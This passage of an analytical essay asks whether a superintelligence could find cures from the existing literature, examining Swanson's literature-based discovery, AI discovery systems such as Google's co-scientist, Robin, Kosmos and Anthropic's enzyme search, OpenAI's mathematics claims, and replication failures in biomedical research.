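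Magnesium has become more accepted in ordinary medical practice than fish oil. American neurologists rated it "probably effective" in a 2012 guideline, according to AAFP's *AAN/AHS Update Recommendations for Migraine Prevention in Adults*. The American Academy of Neurology withdrew that guideline in 2015 because of reports of liver damage from butterbur, a plant extract that the guideline had given its top rating. The academy helped to publish a new guideline on migraine drugs in August 2026. epocrates' *New migraine prevention guideline expands options, clarifies when to use them* (2026) highlights as the main options newer drugs that target CGRP, a molecule involved in migraine, and established ones such as propranolol and topiramate. Nearly forty years after Swanson's paper, magnesium is a cheap supplement that some doctors suggest and that may help some patients, but it isn't a cure.

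### Why the usual tests are too kind

Many groups have since built systems like Arrowsmith. One of the two main ways they test a system is to give it only papers from before 1986 or 1988 and see whether it finds fish oil or magnesium. Better systems rank the right answer higher.

The developers know the answer, so they can adjust the scoring rule or the list of words to ignore until magnesium comes out near the top. There are also only a handful of these well-known cases to try. Swanson and colleagues were fairly careful about this. For the magnesium test, they set aside the list of 9,500 words to ignore that they had built up from earlier searches, and used a list of 365 words that others had compiled. But they tested the scoring on a single case and described their results as only suggestive. A high rank for magnesium also doesn't show how many of the other highly ranked substances would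 have been worthless, since nobody has run trials of those.

The other way to test a system is to give it all the papers up to some date, such as 2010, and have it predict which pairs of terms will first appear together afterwards. This gives thousands of test cases instead of a handful. But much new research follows predictably from old research. Once biologists have linked one protein to a cancer, someone will soon look at closely related proteins, and a system can predict this without any insight into the disease. It can also do well by pairing heavily studied genes with heavily studied diseases.

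Many of these tests also count a prediction as correct if the two terms appear together in a later paper, whatever the paper concludes. Linking magnesium to migraine would count as a success even if every trial had failed. The tests also count a true connection as a mistake if nobody has investigated it yet. Those are the connections one would most want a superintelligence to find, so the scores are a poor measure of how well a system finds them. Another problem is that language models may have seen the later papers in training.

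### How much would a better reasoner help?

A superintelligence would read the full papers, not just match words in titles, and could throw out most of the bad candidates. We can roughly estimate how much that would help.

Suppose there are 10,000 candidate links between drugs and diseases, and 10 of them are true. A filter that passes 90% of the true links and 5% of the false ones would pass 9 true links and about 500 false ones, so fewer than one in fifty of the links that pass would be true. If a better reasoner cut the share of false links that pass to 0.1%, only about 10 false links would pass along with the 9 true ones, and nearly half would be true.

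The difference matters even more once trials begin. Suppose each surviving candidate gets one trial, which detects a real benefit 80% of the time and shows a benefit 5% of the time when there is none.

| False links passed | Links left to test | Share that are true | Share true after a positive trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 508 | 2% | 22% |
| 0.1% | about 19 | 47% | 94% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 90% | 99% |

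With the first filter, researchers would run 508 trials and get about 32 positive results, of which only 7 would be real, and they would need more trials to find out which. With the second filter, they would run 19 trials and get about 8 positive results, nearly all of them real. Most of the waste in drug development comes from testing ideas that turn out to be wrong, so I think better filtering is the best argument for literature-based discovery by a superintelligence. This argument holds even if reading alone can't cure disease.

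But someone still has to run the 19 trials. Without them, a doctor who prescribed all 19 drugs would be wrong about roughly half of them and couldn't tell which. The filter also removed one true link, so none of the trials will find it.

A superintelligence might do better than any row of the table, and at 0.01%, skipping trials of a cheap, safe drug starts to look defensible. But it could still reject only the false links that look different from true ones in the published evidence. The numbers here are also invented. Nobody knows how many of the candidate links are true, and if only one in 10,000 were, every row would look much worse.

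### Was CRISPR waiting in the literature?

Amodei thinks a great many connections have yet to be found, and his evidence is that CRISPR took 25 years to become a gene-editing tool. CRISPR is part of the immune system of bacteria, which store fragments of DNA from viruses that have attacked them and use copies of the fragments to guide proteins that cut up the same viruses when they return. Biologists now use one of these proteins, Cas9, to cut the genes they want to edit.

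The 25 years run from 1987, when Yoshizumi Ishino's group in Osaka noticed odd repeated sequences in a bacterium, to 2012, when Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that they could direct Cas9 to cut DNA at a place they chose. In 1987 nobody knew what the repeats were for. In 2007, researchers at the food company Danisco proved, through experiments on yogurt cultures, that the repeats protect bacteria against viruses. Other groups showed in 2008 that the system targets DNA, and in 2010 that Cas9 cuts it. Charpentier's group found the last essential part, a second small RNA molecule, in 2011. Someone who only read papers could not have put the parts together much before 2011, and the researchers who did took about a year.

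One step does fit Amodei's argument well. In 2003, the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica compared the sequences between the repeats with sequences in public databases and found that some of them came from viruses. He concluded that CRISPR was an immune system. He made this discovery largely by searching existing data, and a superintelligence might have made it as soon as the databases held enough viral sequences. Several journals rejected Mojica's paper, which was not published until 2005.

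Biologists in 1987 also had plenty of other unexplained sequences to choose from, and CRISPR looks like the obvious one to pursue because we now know it worked. Nobody lists the sequences that led nowhere. Estimating how many discoveries are waiting would require knowing how many equally promising leads failed, which is the number of false links in the filtering example. The history of CRISPR is better evidence for the claim about directing experiments, because a superintelligence interested in the repeats in 1987 could probably have completed the necessary experiments in far less than 25 years.

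### Baricitinib for COVID-19

The clearest success began in early 2020, when researchers at BenevolentAI, a London company, searched a large database for an approved drug that might stop the new coronavirus from entering lung cells. The database covered relationships between drugs, proteins and diseases, and software had extracted much of it from published papers. The researchers chose to target AAK1, a protein that helps cells take in viruses. The database contained 378 compounds that block AAK1. Regulators had approved 47 of these for medical use, and six of the 47 blocked it strongly.

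Some of those were cancer drugs with serious side effects. Baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis, looked safer, and it also reduces inflammation by blocking proteins called Janus kinases. The researchers proposed it in *The Lancet* in early February 2020, before most countries had seen many cases. In Swanson's terms, baricitinib was A, AAK1 was B and COVID-19 was C.

Three large trials in hospital patients followed:

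- ACTT-2 gave 1,033 patients the antiviral drug remdesivir, with either baricitinib or a placebo. Those on baricitinib recovered in a median of seven days instead of eight. Fewer of them died (5.1% against 7.8%), but that difference could have been chance.
- COV-BARRIER, with 1,525 patients, missed its main goal of showing that fewer patients got worse. But 8% of the baricitinib group died within 28 days, compared with 13% on placebo.
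- RECOVERY, a British trial of 8,156 patients, found that 12% died within 28 days on baricitinib and 14% on usual care alone.

The US Food and Drug Administration allowed emergency use of baricitinib in November 2020 and gave it full approval in May 2022. The World Health Organization strongly recommends the drug for severe COVID-19, so in this case a search of existing knowledge led to a standard treatment that saves lives.

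It is less clear that baricitinib works by blocking AAK1, the protein BenevolentAI's researchers used to find it. Tofacitinib, an arthritis drug that also blocks Janus kinases but has little effect on AAK1, reduced deaths and respiratory failure in a smaller trial. That suggests baricitinib helps mainly by calming inflammation, and doctors were already considering other anti-inflammatory drugs. BenevolentAI's researchers had also mentioned inflammation from the beginning.

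Baricitinib could also go almost straight into a large trial because its makers had already designed it, tested it in animals and established a safe dose in people. Even so, more than two years passed between the proposal and the RECOVERY result.

Other proposals from the same months also had plausible arguments behind them. Hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, stopped the virus in laboratory cells, and doctors gave it to huge numbers of patients. In the RECOVERY trial, 27% of those who took it died, compared with 25% of those who did not. The WHO advised against routine use of steroids because studies of earlier viruses suggested they might do more harm than good. But in RECOVERY, an inexpensive steroid, dexamethasone, cut the death rate among patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%.

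## What have AI systems discovered so far from existing knowledge?

BenevolentAI's researchers searched a database about drugs and proteins. Large language models have been trained on far more text, including much of the published medical literature, so one might expect them to find links like Swanson's often. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why models with "basically the entire corpus of human knowledge memorized" had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel argued that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure.

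Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) repeats its author's 2023 joke that the models have already made discoveries from existing knowledge and "we just haven't asked them". By 2025 the author was less sure, and Dwarkesh Patel reported that nobody had given him a good answer. The joke is partly right, because a chatbot responds to whatever a user types. A user who asks what helps with Raynaud's syndrome will get the textbook treatments, which are the right answer to that question.

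The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen develops this point in *ai daydreaming*. Chatbots, unlike people, don't think when nobody has asked them anything. Gwern proposes a program that runs in the background and picks pairs of facts at random. One model looks for a link between them, and another judges whether it is worth keeping. This would be expensive, since a million facts make about 500 billion pairs and nearly all of them would produce nothing useful. Gwern therefore suggests that companies would use the program mainly to produce training data for cheaper models.

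A different answer, from the newsletter Understanding AI, is that models lack continual learning, the ability to form new hunches about information they encounter after training. A scientist's hunches improve over five years of work on a problem, while a model starts each task with the same ones. One reader objected that models now take notes as they work, and that developers can later retrain them on the material that accumulates.

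Patel may also have expected too much. People who know a great deal rarely make such discoveries either, and most links that look promising are false. But if the only problem was that nobody had asked for discoveries, systems built to look for new hypotheses should find some. Several groups have since built such systems.

### Google's AI co-scientist

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a co-scientist made up of several agents. Each agent is a copy of Google's Gemini 2.0 model that can use tools and work through a task in many steps. A scientist writes down a research goal. One agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, and another reviews them. A third compares the hypotheses in simulated debates and ranks them by which ones win. Other agents rewrite the best ones and summarise what the winners had in common, so that the next round starts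 from better material. The scientist then receives a ranked list.

This is Swanson's procedure with a far better reader at the last step. But Gemini both writes the hypotheses and judges the debates, so a high rank reflects only Gemini's own assessment of an idea. Google's researchers and their partners therefore tested three sets of proposals in the laboratory.

Gottweis and colleagues first asked an AI system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Experts picked candidates from its list and tested them on leukaemia cells in a dish. Some stopped the cells growing at doses patients could plausibly take. The researchers distinguish candidates that already had some laboratory evidence, such as binimetinib, from "completely novel" ones, such as leflunomide and KIRA6.

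The novelty of some of these findings is doubtful. Leflunomide, an arthritis drug, blocks an enzyme that biologists had identified as a target in this leukaemia in 2016, and companies had already begun trials of other drugs against the same enzyme. KIRA6 is a laboratory compound that no regulator has approved for anything. Doctors had already given binimetinib to leukaemia patients in a small trial published in 2019, and very few responded. It still did well in the laboratory, so success at this stage is weak evidence that a drug will help patients.

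The co-scientist proposed three drug targets for liver fibrosis, which is scarring of the liver, based on epigenetic changes that might help turn healthy cells into scar-forming ones. Epigenetic changes affect which genes are active without altering the DNA sequence. Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford tested drugs against the three targets on organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown from cells, and published the results in *Advanced Science* in 2025. Drugs against two of the targets reduced the scarring. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the United States for a type of lymphoma. Peltz had also chosen two targets himself from the literature, and drugs against those did not help.

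Two of the machine's three targets worked, and neither of the expert's two did. If the five targets had been divided at random, the machine would have got both successful ones about three times in ten. Neither successful target was a new idea. Researchers in Brussels reported in 1999 that a drug of the same kind as vorinostat kept rat liver cells from turning into scar-forming cells, and the title of a 2015 paper proposed the other target, a protein called BRD4, for liver fibrosis. The co-scientist seems to have chosen sensibly among existing ideas, which is useful, but it did not find a treatment that nobody had thought of.

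### The phage tails

The third test received the most attention because its answer was already known but secret. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London study bacteriophages, or phages, the viruses that attack bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to the bacterium. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, make heads but no tails, so they must take tails from phages to spread. A tail can usually attach to only one bacterial species or a few close relatives. Penadés and Costa wanted to know why the same cf-PICIs turn up in many species.

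Their group had already shown in experiments that the heads can pick up tails from the phages of different species, but had not published this when the researchers put the question to the co-scientist. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with a variety of phage tails, which lets them reach more hosts. The discovery and an account of the AI test both appeared in the journal *Cell* in 2025.

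Critics soon pointed to a 2023 paper by the same group, which the system could read. The paper reported that cf-PICIs take tails from phages to spread. At the time, the researchers believed this happened only inside a single infected cell, with the tails of whatever phage was there. The remaining step was to drop that assumption. Penadés himself told *New Scientist* that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system put them together.

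The result still has some value, because literature-based discovery is supposed to join published findings, and the specialists had been slow to take the last step themselves. But that step was short, and the researchers supplied the question knowing that it had a good answer. A laboratory without the secret results would have received several plausible hypotheses and had to test them.

Google's comparison of two days with about ten years is also misleading. Gottweis and colleagues count from 2015, when the group began to explore how cf-PICIs work, so the ten years include the experiments that showed the hypothesis was true. The co-scientist ran none of those experiments, and it relied on the results of earlier ones.

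### Robin and Kosmos

In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, introduced Robin, a system that reads papers, proposes experiments and analyses the results, while humans do the laboratory work. FutureHouse used it to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. After reading several hundred papers, Robin proposed treating the disease by helping certain cells at the back of the eye to engulf more of the debris that collects there, and listed drugs that might do so.

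Scientists tested ten of them in cultured cells. The best was Y-27632, a laboratory compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin then suggested measuring how the compound changed gene activity in the cells, analysed the data, and proposed a second round of drugs. One of these, ripasudil, worked better than Y-27632. It blocks the same enzyme, and Japanese doctors have used it as an eye drop for glaucoma since 2014.

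FutureHouse wrote that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration before. That may be true of this exact drug and disease, but other researchers had already studied ROCK, the enzyme ripasudil blocks, in the wet form, in which leaking blood vessels damage the retina. The tests were also all in cells, and getting cells in a dish to swallow more debris may not improve a patient's sight.

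Robin proposed ripasudil only after it had the results of the first experiments. Its success is therefore a little evidence that a superintelligence could cure disease by directing experiments, but not that it could do so by reading alone.

Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, released a successor called Kosmos in November 2025. A user gives it a dataset and a goal. It then alternates between analysing the data and searching the literature for up to 12 hours, and keeps a shared record of what it has learned so far. An average run involves about 1,500 papers and 42,000 lines of code. Edison had scientists check 102 statements from its reports:

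| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Results of analysing the data | 55 | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine the two | 19 | 57.9% |

The last row matters most for finding a cure, since a new hypothesis is an interpretation. It is also the least certain. With 11 correct out of 19, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Edison itself warned that Kosmos often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant.

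Edison also reported seven discoveries from Kosmos. Three reproduced results that human researchers had already obtained but that Kosmos had not read during the run, as in the phage tail test. The other four were new. In one, Kosmos applied Mendelian randomisation to public genetic data and concluded that higher levels of the enzyme SOD2 may protect the human heart from scarring. Experiments in mice had already suggested this. This is a reasonable way to use old data to answer a causal question, but someone would still have to find a safe drug that raises SOD2 and test it.

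### Anthropic's enzyme system

The most publicised claim of 2026 came from Anthropic, Amodei's own company, which had set up a biology laboratory that spring. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to the company's AI model, Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how Claude searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins, rather than papers. The researchers asked it for interesting examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Ordinary software finds only the features it has been told to look for, and a human expert who would notice other oddities can't inspect that much data. Yoon and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could notice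 such oddities across a database that large.

According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), about 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, collecting more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases, narrowing these to about 3,500 candidate systems and picking around twenty for a closer look. One agent found a long row of repeated sequences next to a reverse transcriptase gene in the DNA of some unusually large phages. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, and Anthropic named the system ART.

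Human scientists then tested it by going back to data that another group had published in 2022, from an experiment in which a phage infected bacteria. They found that the repeats give rise to many small RNA molecules, and saw small RNAs again when they put the repeats into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium. So far the system resembles CRISPR only in its layout, because they have not shown that the enzyme works, that it uses these RNAs, or what any of this does for the phage. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Amodei told the UN Security Council the finding was preliminary but might be a new way of editing genes.

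Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described the enzyme in one of these phages, and a stretch of DNA beside it that doesn't code for a protein. Anthropic acknowledges that others had found the enzyme, but claims to be the first to recognise the repeats and a second gene as parts of the same system.

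Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that. He says he first found these enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the RNAs more than a year before the announcement, from the same 2022 data that Anthropic used, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which summarises *The New York Times*. The group had published none of this, but Mestre had worked with Claude for three years and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) reports that he told a reporter Claude could also access parts of his Google Drive and his Slack messages.

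He does not accuse the company of taking his work on purpose, and says he cannot show that it did. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he offers two explanations. Either information about his work got into the model's training, or the search involved much more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. He considers the second more plausible. Anthropic has replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists have no access to them.

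Nobody outside the company can currently check those statements. If they are true, two groups found the same system independently, which happens in science and supports Amodei's view that public data contain discoveries nobody has made yet. If they are false, Claude partly retrieved what Mestre had told it, and the case shows very little. Even by Anthropic's account, the discovery is at an early stage. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work lies in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

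### From 44 genes to seven particles

Anthropic's next result, in November 2026, allows a rough count of how many of Claude's candidates survived testing. It concerned vaults, which are hollow, barrel-shaped particles. Animal cells contain thousands of them, but nobody knows what they do. Earlier studies had found hints of vault genes in bacteria and phages, but nobody had shown that the proteins these genes encode form vaults.

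*Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that researchers, with Claude's help, searched 15 billion predicted proteins and chose 44 genes to test. They put the genes into *E. coli* and purified 15 of the proteins. Seven of these formed particles that looked like vaults under an electron microscope. Sharper images of frozen samples confirmed the shape of four, according to Thomas, in *Des chercheurs ont utilisé Claude pour cartographier une structure cellulaire en 3D*. The 29 genes whose proteins could not be purified may not have been wrong guesses, since a protein that forms vaults in a phage may fail to dissolve in a different organism. But the researchers would not have tested all 44 genes if anyone could have picked out the seven in advance.

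Claude also helped in the laboratory, where it cut the purification of the particles from three days to 90 minutes. A different procedure that it proposed cost the team two weeks. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently become an adviser to the project, thinks it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to Claude and how much to the company's money, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas found the search results unsurprising and saw the experimental confirmation as the real advance. (Mestre, who had been using Claude to model how such proteins assemble, called this overlap suspicious too. Anthropic denies that his work played any part.)

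### Mathematics

Mathematics is a useful comparison because a proof needs no laboratory. A correct proof solves the problem, and other mathematicians or a computer can check it.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand such problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions he had missed, and Weil deleted the claim.

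The episode was a success as a test of reading, because the answers to ten questions were already in print and the person who kept track of those questions did not know it. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* notes that such searches are most valuable where papers are scattered or use different words for the same thing. Much of the medical literature has the same problems. The mathematician Terence Tao thought at the time that AI would help most in the near future with this kind of tedious work.

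New proofs followed within a year. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, published a set of 68 unsolved Erdős problems. AI solved only two of them in the run where Epoch fixed the budget, but both solutions were new mathematics.

OpenAI's claims are much larger. On 6 October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. All but a few results came from one fixed procedure. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the exceptions include a result on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, and a proof of part of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

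By the middle of October, the checking was far from complete. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release, because all three relied on an argument with a sign error, and that it revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language in which a program checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, that nobody had already solved the problem, and that it was worth solving.

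News reports disagree about how far experts have backed the rest. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed the findings, although it said the batch includes solutions to hundreds of open questions. The confusion may come from the group's role in advising on how to publish the papers, which is a much smaller job than checking them.

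Some papers may be hard to check. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as an editor, he would have rejected it. Until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work, Andrew Sutherland of MIT would treat any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified.

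A dispute like the one over ART has arisen in mathematics. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids and carries a million-dollar prize. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the same problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. In both fields, it is now hard to establish what information a model already had, because researchers discuss unpublished work with the same companies that are looking for discoveries.

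Even if a large share of the manuscripts were wrong, the rest would still be far more than the biomedical systems have produced. Patel's remark that models had made no discoveries was fair in 2023, but it is no longer true of mathematics.

### Why is mathematics ahead?

The obvious explanation is that mathematics needs no experiments. A model that reasons well can produce both an idea and the evidence for it, so the only delay is the time people take to check the proof. In biology it can produce only the idea, and the evidence has to come from experiments. The sign error was found in a day, whereas the RECOVERY result came more than two years after baricitinib was proposed. This is roughly what Kelly would predict.

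But other differences could produce the same pattern, and they have different implications for a superintelligence.

Developers can automatically check millions of a model's attempts at mathematics and train it on the ones that succeed, but they can't do this for hypotheses about liver fibrosis. Today's models may therefore be worse at reasoning about biology than about mathematics, and the low score for interpretation in the Kosmos table fits that. A superintelligence would by definition reason extremely well about both, so this part of the gap would close.

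Missing facts would be harder to overcome. A mathematical problem normally comes with everything needed to solve it, but what ART does for a phage probably isn't recorded anywhere. If so, no amount of intelligence could extract it from the existing data, though a very good reasoner might guess it.

Mathematics and biomedicine also count success differently. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, while the biomedical groups have each reported a handful of cases. Many open problems in mathematics have received little attention, and solving one is more like finding a new use for an enzyme than curing a disease. AI systems might look more successful in biology if they attempted as many problems there and equally modest results counted as successes.

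Time matters as well. A drug that an AI system proposed in 2025 could not have completed the usual trials by the end of 2026, even if the proposal was perfect. The lack of cures from these systems is therefore weak evidence that they cannot find any. (Drugs that AI helped to design from scratch have had longer, and some have reached trials in patients.)

One way to separate these explanations is to ask a system to predict the results of experiments that laboratories have finished but not published. A wrong prediction could still mean either poor reasoning or missing facts, but researchers could check the answers immediately, and the system could not have read them. If the predictions were nearly always right, most experiments would be needed only to convince other people. The phage-tail test and three of Kosmos's discoveries were of this kind, but researchers selected those cases and then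 chose which ones to report. A fair test would need hundreds of results, chosen before anyone saw the predictions, and would have to include the failures. Organisers of a regular contest in predicting protein shapes have done this since 1994, using structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet released. Other scientists came to trust AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, through this contest. Drug companies have thousands of unpublished results that would be suitable for a similar contest about treatments.

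## How complete and reliable is the research literature?

A superintelligence would have plenty of biomedical research to read. PubMed, the main public archive, contains more than 39 million abstracts, according to the Morgridge Institute for Research's *Searching for relevance in a sea of 39 million scientific papers*. But false statements and unrecorded facts are both serious problems in biology. A superintelligence that reasoned flawlessly from false statements could still reach a false conclusion, and it could not use facts that nobody had recorded.

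### How often do published results hold up?

Drug companies often check a published result before they spend money on it. Over about ten years, scientists at Amgen, an American biotechnology company, tried to confirm the findings of 53 "landmark" cancer papers and succeeded with six. Glenn Begley, who had worked on cancer at Amgen, reported this with Ellis in 2012. The scientists had deliberately chosen papers that reported something completely new, so one would expect more failures than usual. When they couldn't reproduce a finding, they tried to contact the original researchers, exchange materials with them and repeat the work under their direction, occasionally in the original laboratory.

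Scientists at the German drug company Bayer reviewed 67 of the company's early projects, most of them on cancer. The published data fully matched the results from Bayer's own laboratories in only 20 to 25% of the projects. In almost two-thirds, the mismatch delayed the project or, more often, ended it. Bayer did not publish enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the papers or the repeat experiments were at fault.

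The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology publicly set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. Other scientists reviewed the researchers' plans before they started. The researchers completed only 50 experiments, from 23 papers, which gave them 158 effects to compare with the originals.

*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that 79% of the effects that were positive in the original papers went in the same direction when the experiments were repeated, though chance alone would produce 50%. The median effect was 85% smaller than in the original papers. A drug that had seemed to halve the size of tumours would shrink them by only 7 or 8% if its effect were 85% smaller. On a stricter test, which required an effect to meet at least three of five statistical criteria, 51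 of 112 effects (46%) held up.

Errington and colleagues describe similar problems with repeating results outside cancer research. The ALS Therapy Development Institute retested more than 100 compounds in mice with a version of ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control the muscles. Earlier studies had reported that the compounds slowed the disease in these mice, but the institute found that none did. Eight of the compounds also failed in clinical trials involving thousands of patients. In another programme, researchers repeated 12 studies of spinal cord injury and clearly confirmed two.

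Most of these projects examined influential or promising papers, which may be less reliable than ordinary ones because surprising results attract attention. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative instead drew on a random sample of the country's life-science papers. It chose 60 experiments that used common methods and assigned each to three laboratories. In eLife's *Reproducibility*, the coordinators reported success rates of 15 to 45%, depending on the criterion, which they revised to 20 to 44% after correcting errors in their data. Many of the repeat experiments were less precise than planned, which lowers some of these rates and raises others.

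A failed replication doesn't prove that the original result was wrong, because the second laboratory may have made the mistake. Scientists may also abandon an effect that is real, as Kane and Kimmelman (2021) point out in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* Nobody knows how often that happens. If it is common, a superintelligence might find useful treatments among the abandoned ideas.

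This doesn't mean that half of biology is false. Doctors see insulin lower blood sugar every day, so nobody needs a replication project to confirm it. But the weakest results tend to be the newest, and a reader looking for an undiscovered cure would often have to depend on those.

### Chains of claims

Errors add up when a conclusion depends on several papers. Suppose the case for a new treatment consists of five claims: a gene is overactive in the disease, the gene's protein damages cells, blocking the protein stops the damage, a certain compound blocks it, and the compound reaches the right tissue. If each claim has a 60% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is about 8%. A superintelligence that relied on these claims would have a sound argument only that often, even if it made no mistakes of its own. If each claim has a 90% chance of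 being right, the figure rises to about 59%.

Evidence can also accumulate, so the 0.08 isn't a fixed limit on what anyone can deduce from unreliable papers. Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Three independent studies then support it, and each result is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. The probability that five claims with that much support are all right would be 0.74. A superintelligence could read every paper in every field, so it could find support for a claim in places where no specialist would look.

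But the studies have to be independent. If all three laboratories used the same mislabelled cells, their results might provide only as much evidence as one study, and the odds would be 1 to 1. Unpublished results can distort the odds even more. If each study had an 80% chance of a positive result when the claim was true and a 20% chance when it was false, a negative result divides the odds by four. If three other laboratories got negative results and never published them, a reader who sees only the three positive papers would calculate odds of 16 to 1, when the true odds are back at their starting value of 1 to 4.

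Bayer's review gives some reason to worry about this, because its scientists found no significant relation between how well a result held up and how many independent groups had published on it. With 67 projects they could easily have missed a modest relation, but one as strong as 16 to 1 would have been hard to overlook. Begley and Ellis also found that some of the papers Amgen could not confirm had led to hundreds of others, which built on the original claim without testing it. Counting those papers as evidence would make a false claim look very well supported.

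### Could a superintelligence spot the bad papers?

A superintelligence could certainly spot some faulty papers. Suppose a paper reports that 12 mice, each scored in whole numbers, had an average score of 3.40. Their scores would have to add up to 40.8, which is impossible, so something is wrong. A machine could run checks like this on every paper ever published, and it could also look for manipulated images. In 2021 the neuroscientist Matthew Schrag noticed signs of tampering in the images of an influential 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease, which *Nature* retracted in 2024.

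Readers can also look for signs of carelessness. Amgen's scientists noticed that the researchers whose results could be reproduced had paid close attention to controls and bias, and had described all their data. Begley developed this into a list of warning signs, which he presented to the US president's science advisers (Begley, 2014). For example, he wanted readers to ask whether the people measuring the results knew which animals had received the treatment, and whether anyone had repeated the experiment.

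People can partly predict which findings will replicate. Before the Brazilian experiments began, seventy researchers estimated how likely each was to succeed, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the strength of the eventual evidence (0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking). A superintelligence should do better, but nobody knows how much better it could do from published information alone.

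An AI that predicts which findings will replicate would also need replications to learn from. Zimmer (2026) recounts that when Adam Russell of DARPA, the US military's research agency, wondered whether AI could judge how trustworthy a study was, scientists first had to collect far more data on replication. The resulting programme, SCORE, involved 865 researchers and 3,900 papers from the social and behavioural sciences. It tested how well humans and machines could predict which findings would replicate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Biology has no programme on that scale yet, and its experiments can fail for reasons that don't affect surveys, such as a bad batch of antibodies.

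In *A Bigger Database*, the programmer who blogs as Glyph (2025) argues that no amount of reading could be enough. Published data may be wrong because of bad methods, laboratory mistakes or fraud, and Glyph claims that the only way to tell is to keep checking the data against reality. That is too strong, because reading can catch some errors, such as the impossible average. But Glyph is right about errors that leave no inconsistency. Suppose a researcher runs an experiment on a useless drug six times, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one positive result is about 26%. If the researcher publishes only a positive result, the paper's numbers will be genuine and consistent. Some researchers told Amgen that they had done something like this, choosing experiments that supported their hypothesis but did not reflect all their data.

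With the raw data, a reader could redo the analysis. According to WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, most results in the social sciences come out the same when the data and code are available, but most papers don't share them. Data sharing was worse in cancer biology. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, found public data for only four of the 193 experiments they wanted to repeat. They asked the original researchers for the rest, but received no data for 68% of the experiments.

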